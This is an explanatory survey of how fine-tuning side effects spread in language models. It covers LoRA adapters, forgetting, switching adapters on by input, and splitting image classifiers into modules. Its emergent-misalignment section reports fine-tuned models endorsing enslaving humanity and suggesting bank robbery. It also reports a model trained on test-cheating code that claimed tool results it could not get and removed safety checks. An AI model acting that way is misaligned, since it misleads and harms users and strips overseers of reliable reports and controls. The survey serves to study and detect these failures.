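Nothing in the adapter's construction ensures that it affects only claims forms, though the insurer may also assume this. The number of trained parameters does not limit which inputs are affected, as the edits to the two-unit network showed. Being able to remove the adapter helps only after someone has noticed a problem.

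The adapter's weights limit how much it can change one layer's output. If σ is the largest factor by which BA can lengthen a vector, the output changes by at most σ times the length of x, but later layers can enlarge that change. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) uses a simplified model of attention to bound how long a model with an adapter stays close to the original as its tokens evolve. The bound depends on the size of the adapter's change, among other quantities. The proof covers only the simplified model, and the evidence that real models follow the predicted trends is experimental.

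### The argument that adapters barely act on other inputs

Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki (2025) give the main argument for confinement in *LoRAtorio*. The adapter responds only to the part of x that lies in the subspace spanned by the rows of A. If x is nearly at right angles to that subspace, Ax is close to zero and so is the change in the output. They argue that inputs unlike the training data often lie outside the subspace, so the adapter should have little effect on them.

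This is plausible because a random vector with 4,096 components has on average 16/4,096 of its squared length in a given 16-dimensional subspace, so only about a sixteenth of its length lies there. Foteinopoulou and colleagues also have evidence from image generators. They tested adapters trained to draw particular characters on prompts written for other adapters. The outputs were closer to the original model's than when the prompts matched the adapter.

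Another of their measurements weakens the case. They ran nine adapters with no prompt, using 100 random seeds, and compared the outputs with the original model's. The KL divergence ranged from 9.43 for an adapter trained on a background to 36.44 for one trained on a style. These values are rough because the team estimated them from a two-dimensional summary of the outputs, but the adapters clearly changed the model's outputs even without a prompt that called for them.

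The argument assumes that inputs from other tasks lie outside the subspace. But real inputs are not random vectors, and training on one task does nothing to keep the subspace away from those inputs. In an invented example, x has two components, the first large for all text and the second large only for claims letters. Training requires Ax to be 3 for a claims letter.

| Input | x | Ax if A = (0, 1) | Ax if A = (0.3, 0) |
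| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims letter | (10, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Recipe | (10, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Naval history | (10, −1) | −1 | 3 |

Both adapters do equally well on claims letters, so training data containing only claims letters gives no basis for choosing between them. A training procedure biased toward small weights would even tend to produce something close to the second adapter. The smallest A that gives 3 for the claims letter is about (0.28, 0.08), which gives 2.8 for the recipe.

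### The same vector on an unrelated passage

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found real adapters that behave much like the second one in the table. They trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights. In one task the model had to choose consistently between risky and safe options. In others it had to predict the outputs of an unnamed function or the distances from an unnamed city.

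For each task, the researchers recorded the vector BAx that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They then calculated the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of these 40 vectors, where 1 means that two vectors lie along the same line and 0 means that they are at right angles. In every task compared, nearly all the values were close to 1. The adapter therefore added nearly the same vector, up to sign and length, to the Trafalgar passage as to the data it was trained on.

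The measurement ignores the vectors' sign and length, so they could have been much shorter on the Trafalgar passage, which would partly support the argument for confinement. Wang and colleagues also chose tasks on which fine-tuned models were already known to generalise in surprising ways, and used only one unrelated passage.

Adding a constant vector also doesn't have to change every answer. For one task, Wang and colleagues trained a model to act riskily when the prompt contained a trigger and safely otherwise. Adding a constant vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was there, was enough to produce this behaviour on new examples of the same kind. The rest of the network made the vector's effect depend on the prompt. An engineer therefore can't tell from A and B which answers will change, even if they know exactly what the adapter adds.

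### Forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning

Researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing the whole model on older tasks, and they call a loss of earlier abilities forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They trained the model on code or mathematics, using either large amounts of raw text or question-and-answer examples, then measured its average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science.

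| Training data | Accuracy on old tasks after full fine-tuning | Accuracy on old tasks after LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, raw text | 54.5% | 61.7% (rank 256) |
| Code, question and answer | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 61.3% | 61.6% (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, question and answer | 55.9% | 56.7% (rank 256) |

LoRA preserved much more of the old performance than full fine-tuning after training on code, but almost the same amount after training on mathematics. It also learned less in some cases. After training on raw code, the best LoRA model solved 22.4% of the programming problems, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. With question-and-answer data, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, while the more common rank 16 reached 35.8% after four passes through the data.

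Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will usually forget less, so comparing forgetting is most useful between models that have learned equally well. In that comparison, LoRA did better for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

Later work confirmed part of this result and found exceptions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well. However, with high learning rates, which make each training step larger, LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning in one comparison (6.62 versus 5.30, where lower is better) and less in another (0.43 versus 2.69).

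An adapter's low rank does not by itself confine the change, and LoRA can still forget a lot even where it forgets less than full fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found "very significant" forgetting with standard LoRA in models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and it seemed to get worse as the models grew. Mixing in data resembling the old training data and penalising divergence from the original model together nearly removed the forgetting, with a mild loss of learning on the new task. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a penalty on changes that matter for older data recovered about four percentage points.

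### Measurements close to the task

Averages over distant tasks can hide damage to neighbouring ones. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) tested adapters on 72 sets of off-task questions, grouped by their similarity to GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. An adapter trained on correct worked solutions raised the GSM8K score of Qwen 2.5, in its version with 7 billion weights, from 77.6% to 83.2%. But on harder mathematics, a model with such an adapter kept only 44% of the original model's accuracy.

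They also trained an adapter on deliberately mismatched solutions, each with the right final answer but the working from another problem. This adapter cut accuracy on GSM8K to 23.7%. After they severely compressed it, the model scored 82.9% on GSM8K and kept 97% of the original model's accuracy on harder mathematics. Two adapters with nearly the same score on the new task therefore had very different side effects. A control experiment showed that the size of the update didn't fully explain the difference.

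The 44% figure comes from one model and may partly reflect a change in how that model presents its answers. Even so, a developer who tested only the target task would have seen an improvement of nearly six points and missed a large regression in the same subject.

An adapter can be restricted to some of the layers to try to confine its effects. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, adapted all the layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model or only a quarter of them, at the beginning, middle or end. They taught the model five kinds of new behaviour. For each kind, they wrote 150 similar-looking prompts where the new behaviour should not apply. The table gives some of their results.

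| New behaviour | Layers adapted | Learned it | Applied it to new cases | Withheld it where it didn't apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new word for a known concept | All | 99.7% | 84.9% | 39.7% |
| A new word for a known concept | First quarter | 97.2% | 40.6% | 68.0% |
| An action to take in certain situations | All | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| An action to take in certain situations | Middle quarter | 88.0% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
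| A rule of cause and effect | All | 100% | 80.2% | 50.0% |
| A rule of cause and effect | Middle quarter | 98.5% | 68.0% | 50.0% |

For the new word, adapting only the early layers reduced the errors on similar prompts but halved the model's success on new cases. For the other two behaviours in the table, the restriction did not improve confinement. An adapter can also appear confined because it makes the model too cautious. After the team taught the model to recognise complete procedures, the model with adapters in the last layers wrongly marked 8.3% of the valid ones as incomplete.

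The similar prompts are a demanding test, and the team did not check unrelated abilities. The results suggest that the side effects depend on placement, but the best placement varies by behaviour, so a developer would have to find it by testing. Narrow training can also lead to broad misbehaviour on prompts unrelated to the training data.

### Whether divergence predicts forgetting

The developers of the claims-form adapter can't test every old task, so they would benefit from a measurement on the new task that could indicate damage to old ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes the average KL divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities, measured only on inputs from the new task.

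The study's aim was to explain why two ways of training differ in how much they make a model forget. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. In experiments with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting at the same level of success on the new task.

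To find out why, they built a small network that could tell even digits from odd ones and recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, in many ways, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. A curve based on divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, divergence accounted for 71%.

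Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a more direct test on the small network. They worked out which correct labels would move the network least from its original outputs, and used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which supports their view that the amount of divergence matters more than the training method. They say they don't know why divergence on the new task should harm performance on old ones.

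*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but found a weaker link between forgetting and divergence. The correlation across all models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Some of the results show where divergence fails to predict forgetting.

| Model and new task | Training | Divergence | Average drop on other tasks |
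| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | On its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | On a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | On its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | On a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 points |

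The third model diverged more than ten times as far as the first but forgot almost nothing. Part of that difference in divergence may come from answer length, if the measure adds up divergence over whole answers. Answer length wouldn't explain the two general-knowledge comparisons, in which the model that diverged less forgot more.

Both teams can be right about their own data. Reinforcement learning produced low divergence and little forgetting, while supervised training produced more of both, so pooling their results creates a correlation between divergence and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found the relation less consistent when they compared two kinds of supervised training. A developer choosing between two versions of an adapter would often make that kind of comparison.

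Later tests were mixed too. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each calculation used only six models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that divergence tracked forgetting under a method that tries random changes to the weights, but not under reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) still uses average divergence on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting.

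Very high divergence seems to be a useful warning sign. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared 48 fine-tuning set-ups, with and without LoRA. Most had a divergence between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, and above 0.3 the model's helpfulness score collapsed. A low value within that range isn't a good enough reason to skip tests, and an average doesn't show which old behaviour has changed.

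If the developer has old inputs, it is better to measure divergence on those. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, so divergence on old inputs measures forgetting directly rather than predicting it. But this measurement covers only the inputs that the developer has kept.

### Switching the adapter on only for recognised inputs

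Because the adapter is separate from W, a developer can leave it off for most requests. Let g(x) be a switch that examines a request x and gives 1 if the request belongs to the task and 0 otherwise. Each adapted layer then computes, for the vector h that reaches it,

Wh + g(x) · BAh

If g(x) is 0, every layer computes the same thing as before, so the model gives its old output. The output can therefore change only for requests where g(x) = 1. This is bounded impact as defined earlier, and proving it requires no tests and no knowledge of A or B.

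It also allows the same kind of regression scoping as for the infusion pump. The engineer runs the switch on every old test and skips those for which it gives 0. The switch must give one value for the whole request, because otherwise vectors altered at one token would influence later ones. In a conversation, the old model may also have to continue from text that the adapter helped to write. The old model processes that text exactly as it would have before the adapter was added, but it might never have received that text without the adapter.

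The bound's usefulness depends on what switches the adapter on. If a clerk does it by pressing a button marked "Fill in claims form", the set is easy to understand, and the developer can compare it with the requirement. If a trained classifier does it, the set contains whatever the classifier accepts, which may include requests that have nothing to do with claims.

A small error rate can matter a lot when the task is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 daily requests are claims letters, and the classifier accepts 95% of them but also 1% of everything else. The adapter then handles 950 claims letters and 990 other requests, so more than half of the requests it handles are off-task. The remaining 50 claims letters go to the old model, which wasn't trained for this task.

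LoRAtorio shows how a switch can fail. It compares each adapter's output with the original model's and gives more weight to the adapters that differ most, on the theory that an adapter diverges where it is relevant, but a bad adapter also diverges. Foteinopoulou and colleagues tested this with two deliberately corrupted adapters, one trained to memorise a single image and the other registered under the wrong concept. A corrupted adapter received the largest weight for 17% of the prompts and more than an equal share of the weight for 83%. The team could detect both beforehand because they diverged much more than the five sound adapters. LoRAtorio's method for choosing from a large pool also always selects a fixed number of adapters, so no setting guarantees that the original model is used alone.

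Ramnauth and Scassellati note that some model editors also have a switch that decides when an edit should apply and otherwise leaves the original model to answer. As with an adapter, the guarantee covers every request that the switch rejects, but the developer has to establish separately that it rejects the right ones. Tests on a random sample of real traffic can put an upper bound on how often it wrongly accepts a request, but can't show that it never does. If the switch is a neural network, retraining it can change its decision on any request, including those the developer had skipped testing.

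## Narrow fine-tuning that changed behaviour on unrelated prompts

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The team called this emergent misalignment. It is a clear exception to the assumption that a change has less effect on prompts that are less like the training data. Choosing tests by task relies on that assumption. For example, an insurer that adds an adapter for claims forms would probably test it on claims forms, then on similar work such as summarising letters, but might never test it on unrelated questions.

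### From insecure code to malicious answers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *Misaligned Large Language Models May Spread Harm Across Tasks* (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so at least 80% of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical reflections, for example, the fine-tuned model answered that AI should enslave humanity. The summary also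 reports the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba Cloud.

The control datasets matter because fine-tuning on any data might have done this damage. Betley's matched controls did not produce the effect. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran a larger set of controls. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 questions from Betley's study. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

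Models became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are also harder to spot when checking training data by eye.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four models with public weights. They used good and subtly harmful advice on medicine, law and security, and collected 240 answers to eight open-ended questions from each fine-tuned model. The ranges below cover the three subjects.

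| Model | Misaligned after good advice | Misaligned after harmful advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% to 0.4% | 22.9% to 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% to 0.4% | 20.7% to 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 0.4% | 16.7% to 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25.4% to 35.0% |

A language model wrote the harmful answers in all these replications, and training on human writing has had a much weaker effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code and wrong mathematics answers that people had written. As long as the models stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned. Vetter and colleagues trained models on web documents about villains and domination, and could not reliably produce coherent misalignment. When they trained on new questions and answers that a language model had written based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%. The team doesn't know whether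 the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing caused the increase. An insurer that trains on letters its own staff wrote may therefore run less risk than one that buys synthetic examples.

The share of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues, using 6,000 examples in total, found mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

### A single adapter of rank one

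Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that would still produce emergent misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, they reduced it to a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with one such adapter by training a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 trained numbers. It can shift the layer's output only forwards or backwards along a single direction, but the shift can be large. Rao and colleagues used a scaling factor of 256 to enlarge it. As in the two-unit network, the number of altered weights is a poor guide to the effect.

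A developer might still expect a higher rank to spread a behaviour further. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this by fine-tuning five models on unsafe advice about one topic and measuring how often they gave unsafe advice about others. For each pair of topics, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on other topic) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topic)

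The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The slope β describes how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the slopes for adapters of different ranks and for full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, also changed the slope by no more than 0.13. Changing the learning rate or stopping training earlier mostly moved a model along the same line, so the behaviour spread less only because the model had learned it less well.

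Restricting training to certain layers did change the slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. A hypothetical example with α = −0.8 illustrates the effect such a difference can have.

| Unsafe answers on trained topic | On other topic, β = 0.6 | On other topic, β = 0.4 |
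| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6% | 9% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% | 49% | 39% |

The lower slope helps only when the model has learned the behaviour well, and even then much of the behaviour still spreads. The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy. The benefit of placement also depended on the behaviour with Ramnauth and Scassellati's adapters.

### A shared direction for a general trait

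Wang and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, its first long training on general text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, or personas, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious personas because they are more likely to give such advice. They would also give bad answers about money, politics and loneliness, so the model's answers on those topics change too.

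The team used a sparse autoencoder to look for such characters inside GPT-4o. The autoencoder is a second network that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The team selected the 1,000 directions whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model writes.

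Ten directions had the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest of these was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones without error in the fine-tuning domains the team examined.

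Vetter and colleagues found similar directions in all four of their models. Steering Gemma 3 with one of them made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than any of their fine-tuning produced. Randomly chosen directions from the same pool almost never had this effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model, which adds to the evidence that they exist before fine-tuning.

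This is good evidence that the directions can cause misalignment, but more than one direction is involved. In Gemma 2, different directions produced different kinds of misaligned answer. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other directions become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them restores alignment. Steering also doesn't fully explain how fine-tuning spreads a behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering had the strongest effect in the middle layers, whereas training the early layers gave the steepest slopes.

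For impact analysis, a shared direction is like a variable that two distant functions in a program both use. An engineer could search the infusion pump's code for that variable, but researchers found the connection between code and advice in GPT-4o only after the model had given bad answers.

### How robust are the effect and its reversal?

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well.

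Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tested it throughout. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and the second round of risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the original result depended heavily on this difference, which was unrelated to safety. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could make the realigned model misaligned again.

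Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal warning sign that Turner's team had reported, a sudden turn in the adapter's weights as misalignment set in. They saw occasional turns, but these didn't reliably coincide with changes in the model's answers. This weakens the case for watching adapter weights during training, but it doesn't directly challenge the persona directions, which researchers find in the model's activity as it processes text.

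The study covers one base model and mostly one dataset, and its authors do not claim that the effect is absent.

Control experiments by several teams gave consistent results, so the effect is unlikely to be an artefact, but the evidence for a quick and lasting fix is weak.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied which prompts the misalignment affects. They built 12 datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one dataset at a time, then tested them on all 12 datasets and on 240 prompts about a wider range of topics.

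Misalignment spread easily between topics, but usually most strongly to prompts that had the same task as the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned to give harmful tutoring in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance too. Fine-tuning on harmful advice also strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both tasks involve telling the user what to do. Open-ended prompts produced more misaligned answers than constrained ones, such as requests to summarise a mathematics passage, which leave little room for a coherent but harmful reply.

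These results confirm that the changed behaviour spreads to unrelated prompts, but suggest that it doesn't affect them all equally. They also help developers decide what to test first, since the kind of request matters more than its subject. The other tasks are still worth testing, because their rates were lower but often well above zero.

Askin and colleagues found that good data from almost any of the 12 datasets brought misalignment close to zero, which matches Wang's result. However, Rao's experiment shows why a developer should compare answer lengths before trusting such a fix, and should retest the model after any later training.

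### Forecasting the change from the training data

If bad data strengthens a direction that already exists, a developer might be able to detect the risk before training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed persona vectors partly for this purpose. The method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. From that description it collects the model's internal activity with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other:

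persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The developer then measures how far the proposed training answers lie along this vector. If they lie further along it than the model's own answers, training will probably strengthen the trait.

The weakness is that somebody has to name the trait first. A reviewer of Betley's data could have thought of carelessness or poor security, but would have had little reason to describe a wish to enslave humanity. A low score for sycophancy wouldn't have revealed that wish.

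Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested forecasts for 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. They fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to see which failures became more common. The forecaster had to predict these increases for the five strongest models and for datasets it had not seen during its own training.

Leading language models did little better than chance when the team simply asked them for a forecast, with AUROC values between 0.48 and 0.65. The team's own method reached 0.80. In this method, an AI agent reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes a model towards each failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

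- how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- the agent's rating for that failure
- the agent's highest rating for any failure
- how often the model already showed the failure before training

The regression relied almost entirely on the highest rating for any failure. This fits a general trait, because data that push strongly towards one kind of misbehaviour tend to produce others. But on a test set in which half the failures appeared and half did not, the method was right only 69.7% of the time. It can help decide which datasets to inspect, but it is too unreliable for deciding which tests to skip.

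Reviewers can also read the training data and find no sign of the problem. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned Llama model write solutions to mathematics problems, then fine-tuned the original model on them. That model's misalignment rate on medical and sports prompts rose from 6.7% to 25.6%. To predict this, a reviewer would have needed to know which model wrote the solutions, so developers should record where synthetic data came from as well as what it contains.

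A developer can make another kind of forecast with Mukherjee's line. After measuring several fine-tuned models on two topics, the developer can use a new model's unsafe rate on one topic to predict its rate on the other. When the team left one model out and predicted its results from the rest, the median R² (the share of variation that the prediction explains) was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The developer still has to decide which trait to measure, and has to train the new model before measuring it.

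### Testing only the fine-tuned task

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to write code and tests only whether the programs run. Insecure programs often run without errors, so a model that writes them could pass every test. Testing for security flaws as well would reveal the insecure code, but not that the model now gives dangerous advice to lonely users.

Adding a standard safety benchmark may not reveal these changes. Rao and colleagues tried StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Their model gave harmful answers mainly to harmless questions.

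A few open-ended questions can detect a large effect. If 20% of answers are misaligned, 20 independent answers will almost certainly include at least one misaligned answer. Detecting rare faults takes far more tests, as it does when a company replaces a whole model. Repeated answers to the same eight questions are less informative than independent ones, since the model may fail only on questions outside that set.

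The developer should therefore compare the old and new models on the new task, the same kind of request on other topics, and a varied set of ordinary conversations. Internal measurements can help the developer spot a suspicious model. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona direction become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

The questions that exposed emergent misalignment can miss a related fault. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on their tests, for example by altering or skipping them. The model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. But in other evaluations, it was more likely than a model trained on honest answers to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal.

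## Splitting an image classifier into one module per class

Fine-tuning on insecure code could change a model's advice about money because both depend on the same weights. Some software engineers have therefore tried to divide trained networks into modules, the structure that makes impact analysis workable in code. They split a classifier that recognises ten kinds of object into ten modules, one for each class. If the classifier is poor at recognising trucks, a developer could then replace the truck module without changing the other nine.

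The work began in 2020 with fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Pan and Rajan extended their earlier method to convolutional networks, a common type for images, in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021). Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues adapted it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, in *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022). In one of their examples, the requirements changed because the European Commission wanted its translation system to support non-EU languages. They propose adding an English-to-Ukrainian module from another model instead of retraining the whole model.

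### From one network to ten modules

Pan and Rajan's method is designed for ReLU networks. To make a cat module, they take the following steps:

1. They run training images of cats through the network and remove every unit that outputs zero for all of them.
2. The remaining network tends to call everything a cat, because it has lost the units that recognised other things. They therefore run a similar number of images from the other classes and bring back some of the units those images need.
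3. They merge all the outputs except "cat" into one "not cat" output by averaging the weights that lead to them.
4. They work backwards from the output and remove units that contribute only to "not cat".

Convolutional layers need different treatment because they apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Removing a weight at one position would remove it everywhere, so Pan and Rajan leave the weights in place and record which positions in the layer's output the cat module should ignore. Recurrent networks reuse their weights at every time step, so Imtiaz and colleagues tried both one set of altered weights for all steps and a separate set for each step.

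To classify an image, the developer runs all the modules and takes the answer of the most confident one.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* that these modules contain many zeros but take up as much space as the original network. Their two methods make the modules smaller by removing whole kernels. VGG-16, a common image network, has 4,224 kernels, so there are 2⁴²²⁴ possible modules for each class. The first method, CNNSplitter, groups the kernels and searches for good combinations by repeatedly mixing and mutating candidates. The second, GradSplitter, learns by gradient descent which kernels to keep. On average, its modules kept 36.88% of the kernels, and the recombined classifier lost 0.58% in accuracy.

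### Splitting is already a change

The next table gives some of Pan and Rajan's results for ResNet image classifiers, using the version of their method that lost the least accuracy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-200 has 200 classes. The last column ranges from 0, if a module has nothing in common with the whole network, to 1, if they are identical.

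| Data and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy of recombined modules | Similarity of module to network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 46.3% | 45.6% | 0.63 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-20 | 33.2% | 32.6% | 0.75 |

Splitting nine networks into modules reduced their accuracy by an average of 1.77%, but ResNet-32 lost 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 before any module was replaced. Imtiaz and colleagues split 60 recurrent models with an average accuracy loss of 0.6%.

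The modules together can be as accurate as the original network and still give different answers on some inputs, so *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with the original's. It uses the 20% of test inputs on which the original network's two highest scores are closest, because a small disturbance is most likely to change the answer there. A split passes if the recombined modules disagree with the original on at most 10% of these inputs, no two modules share more than half of their combined units, and each module leaves out at least 30% of the network.

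Lee and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, on CIFAR-10, and neither passed in any configuration. The modules agreed with the original network often enough only when they were nearly identical to one another. Lee and colleagues suggest that image networks spread the information about each class over many shared features. If so, better search methods may still not find cleanly separable modules in an ordinarily trained network.

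### Building the separation into training

Software engineers judge modules by cohesion, which is how closely the parts of a module belong together, and coupling, which is how much modules depend on one another. Good modules have high cohesion and low coupling. MwT, short for "modularizing while training", puts both into the training objective, so that the network becomes easier to split as it learns. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, describe it as attaching an extra component to each layer to choose the weights for each class, which doubles the training time. Their own method, MODA, works on the units' outputs instead:

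loss = classification error + 1.0 · L_aff + 1.0 · L_dis + 0.3 · L_com

The first added term, L_aff, is low when images of the same class activate similar units, so it rewards cohesion. L_dis is low when images of different classes activate different units, which reduces coupling. L_com penalises activity in general, so that each class uses few units.

MODA measures similarity by the cosine between two lists of unit outputs. For example, two cat images that give (3, 4, 0, 0) and (6, 8, 0, 0) have a cosine of 1, and a dog image that gives (0, 0, 5, 2) has a cosine of 0 with either. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a cosine of 0 means that no unit is active for both images. After training, each module keeps the units that are active on at least 90% of its class's training images.

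Ngo and colleagues compared MODA with MwT, GradSplitter and INCITE, another method that splits a network after training. The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, averaged over tasks that use 2 to 10 of the classes. The undivided network scored 95.2%. Size and overlap are shares of the network's total weights, and the last column is overlap divided by size.

| Method | Accuracy | Module size | Overlap between two modules | Share of a module's weights also in another |
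| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 94% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 98% |
| MwT, without retraining | 47.9% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 97% |
| MODA | 94.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |

MODA's modules are much smaller than the others and lose little accuracy. The test was unfavourable to MwT, since its designers intended developers to retrain the combined modules. An overlap of 1.4% is about half of a typical module. Modules share over 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers, which detect features such as edges, and under 0.15% in the last three.

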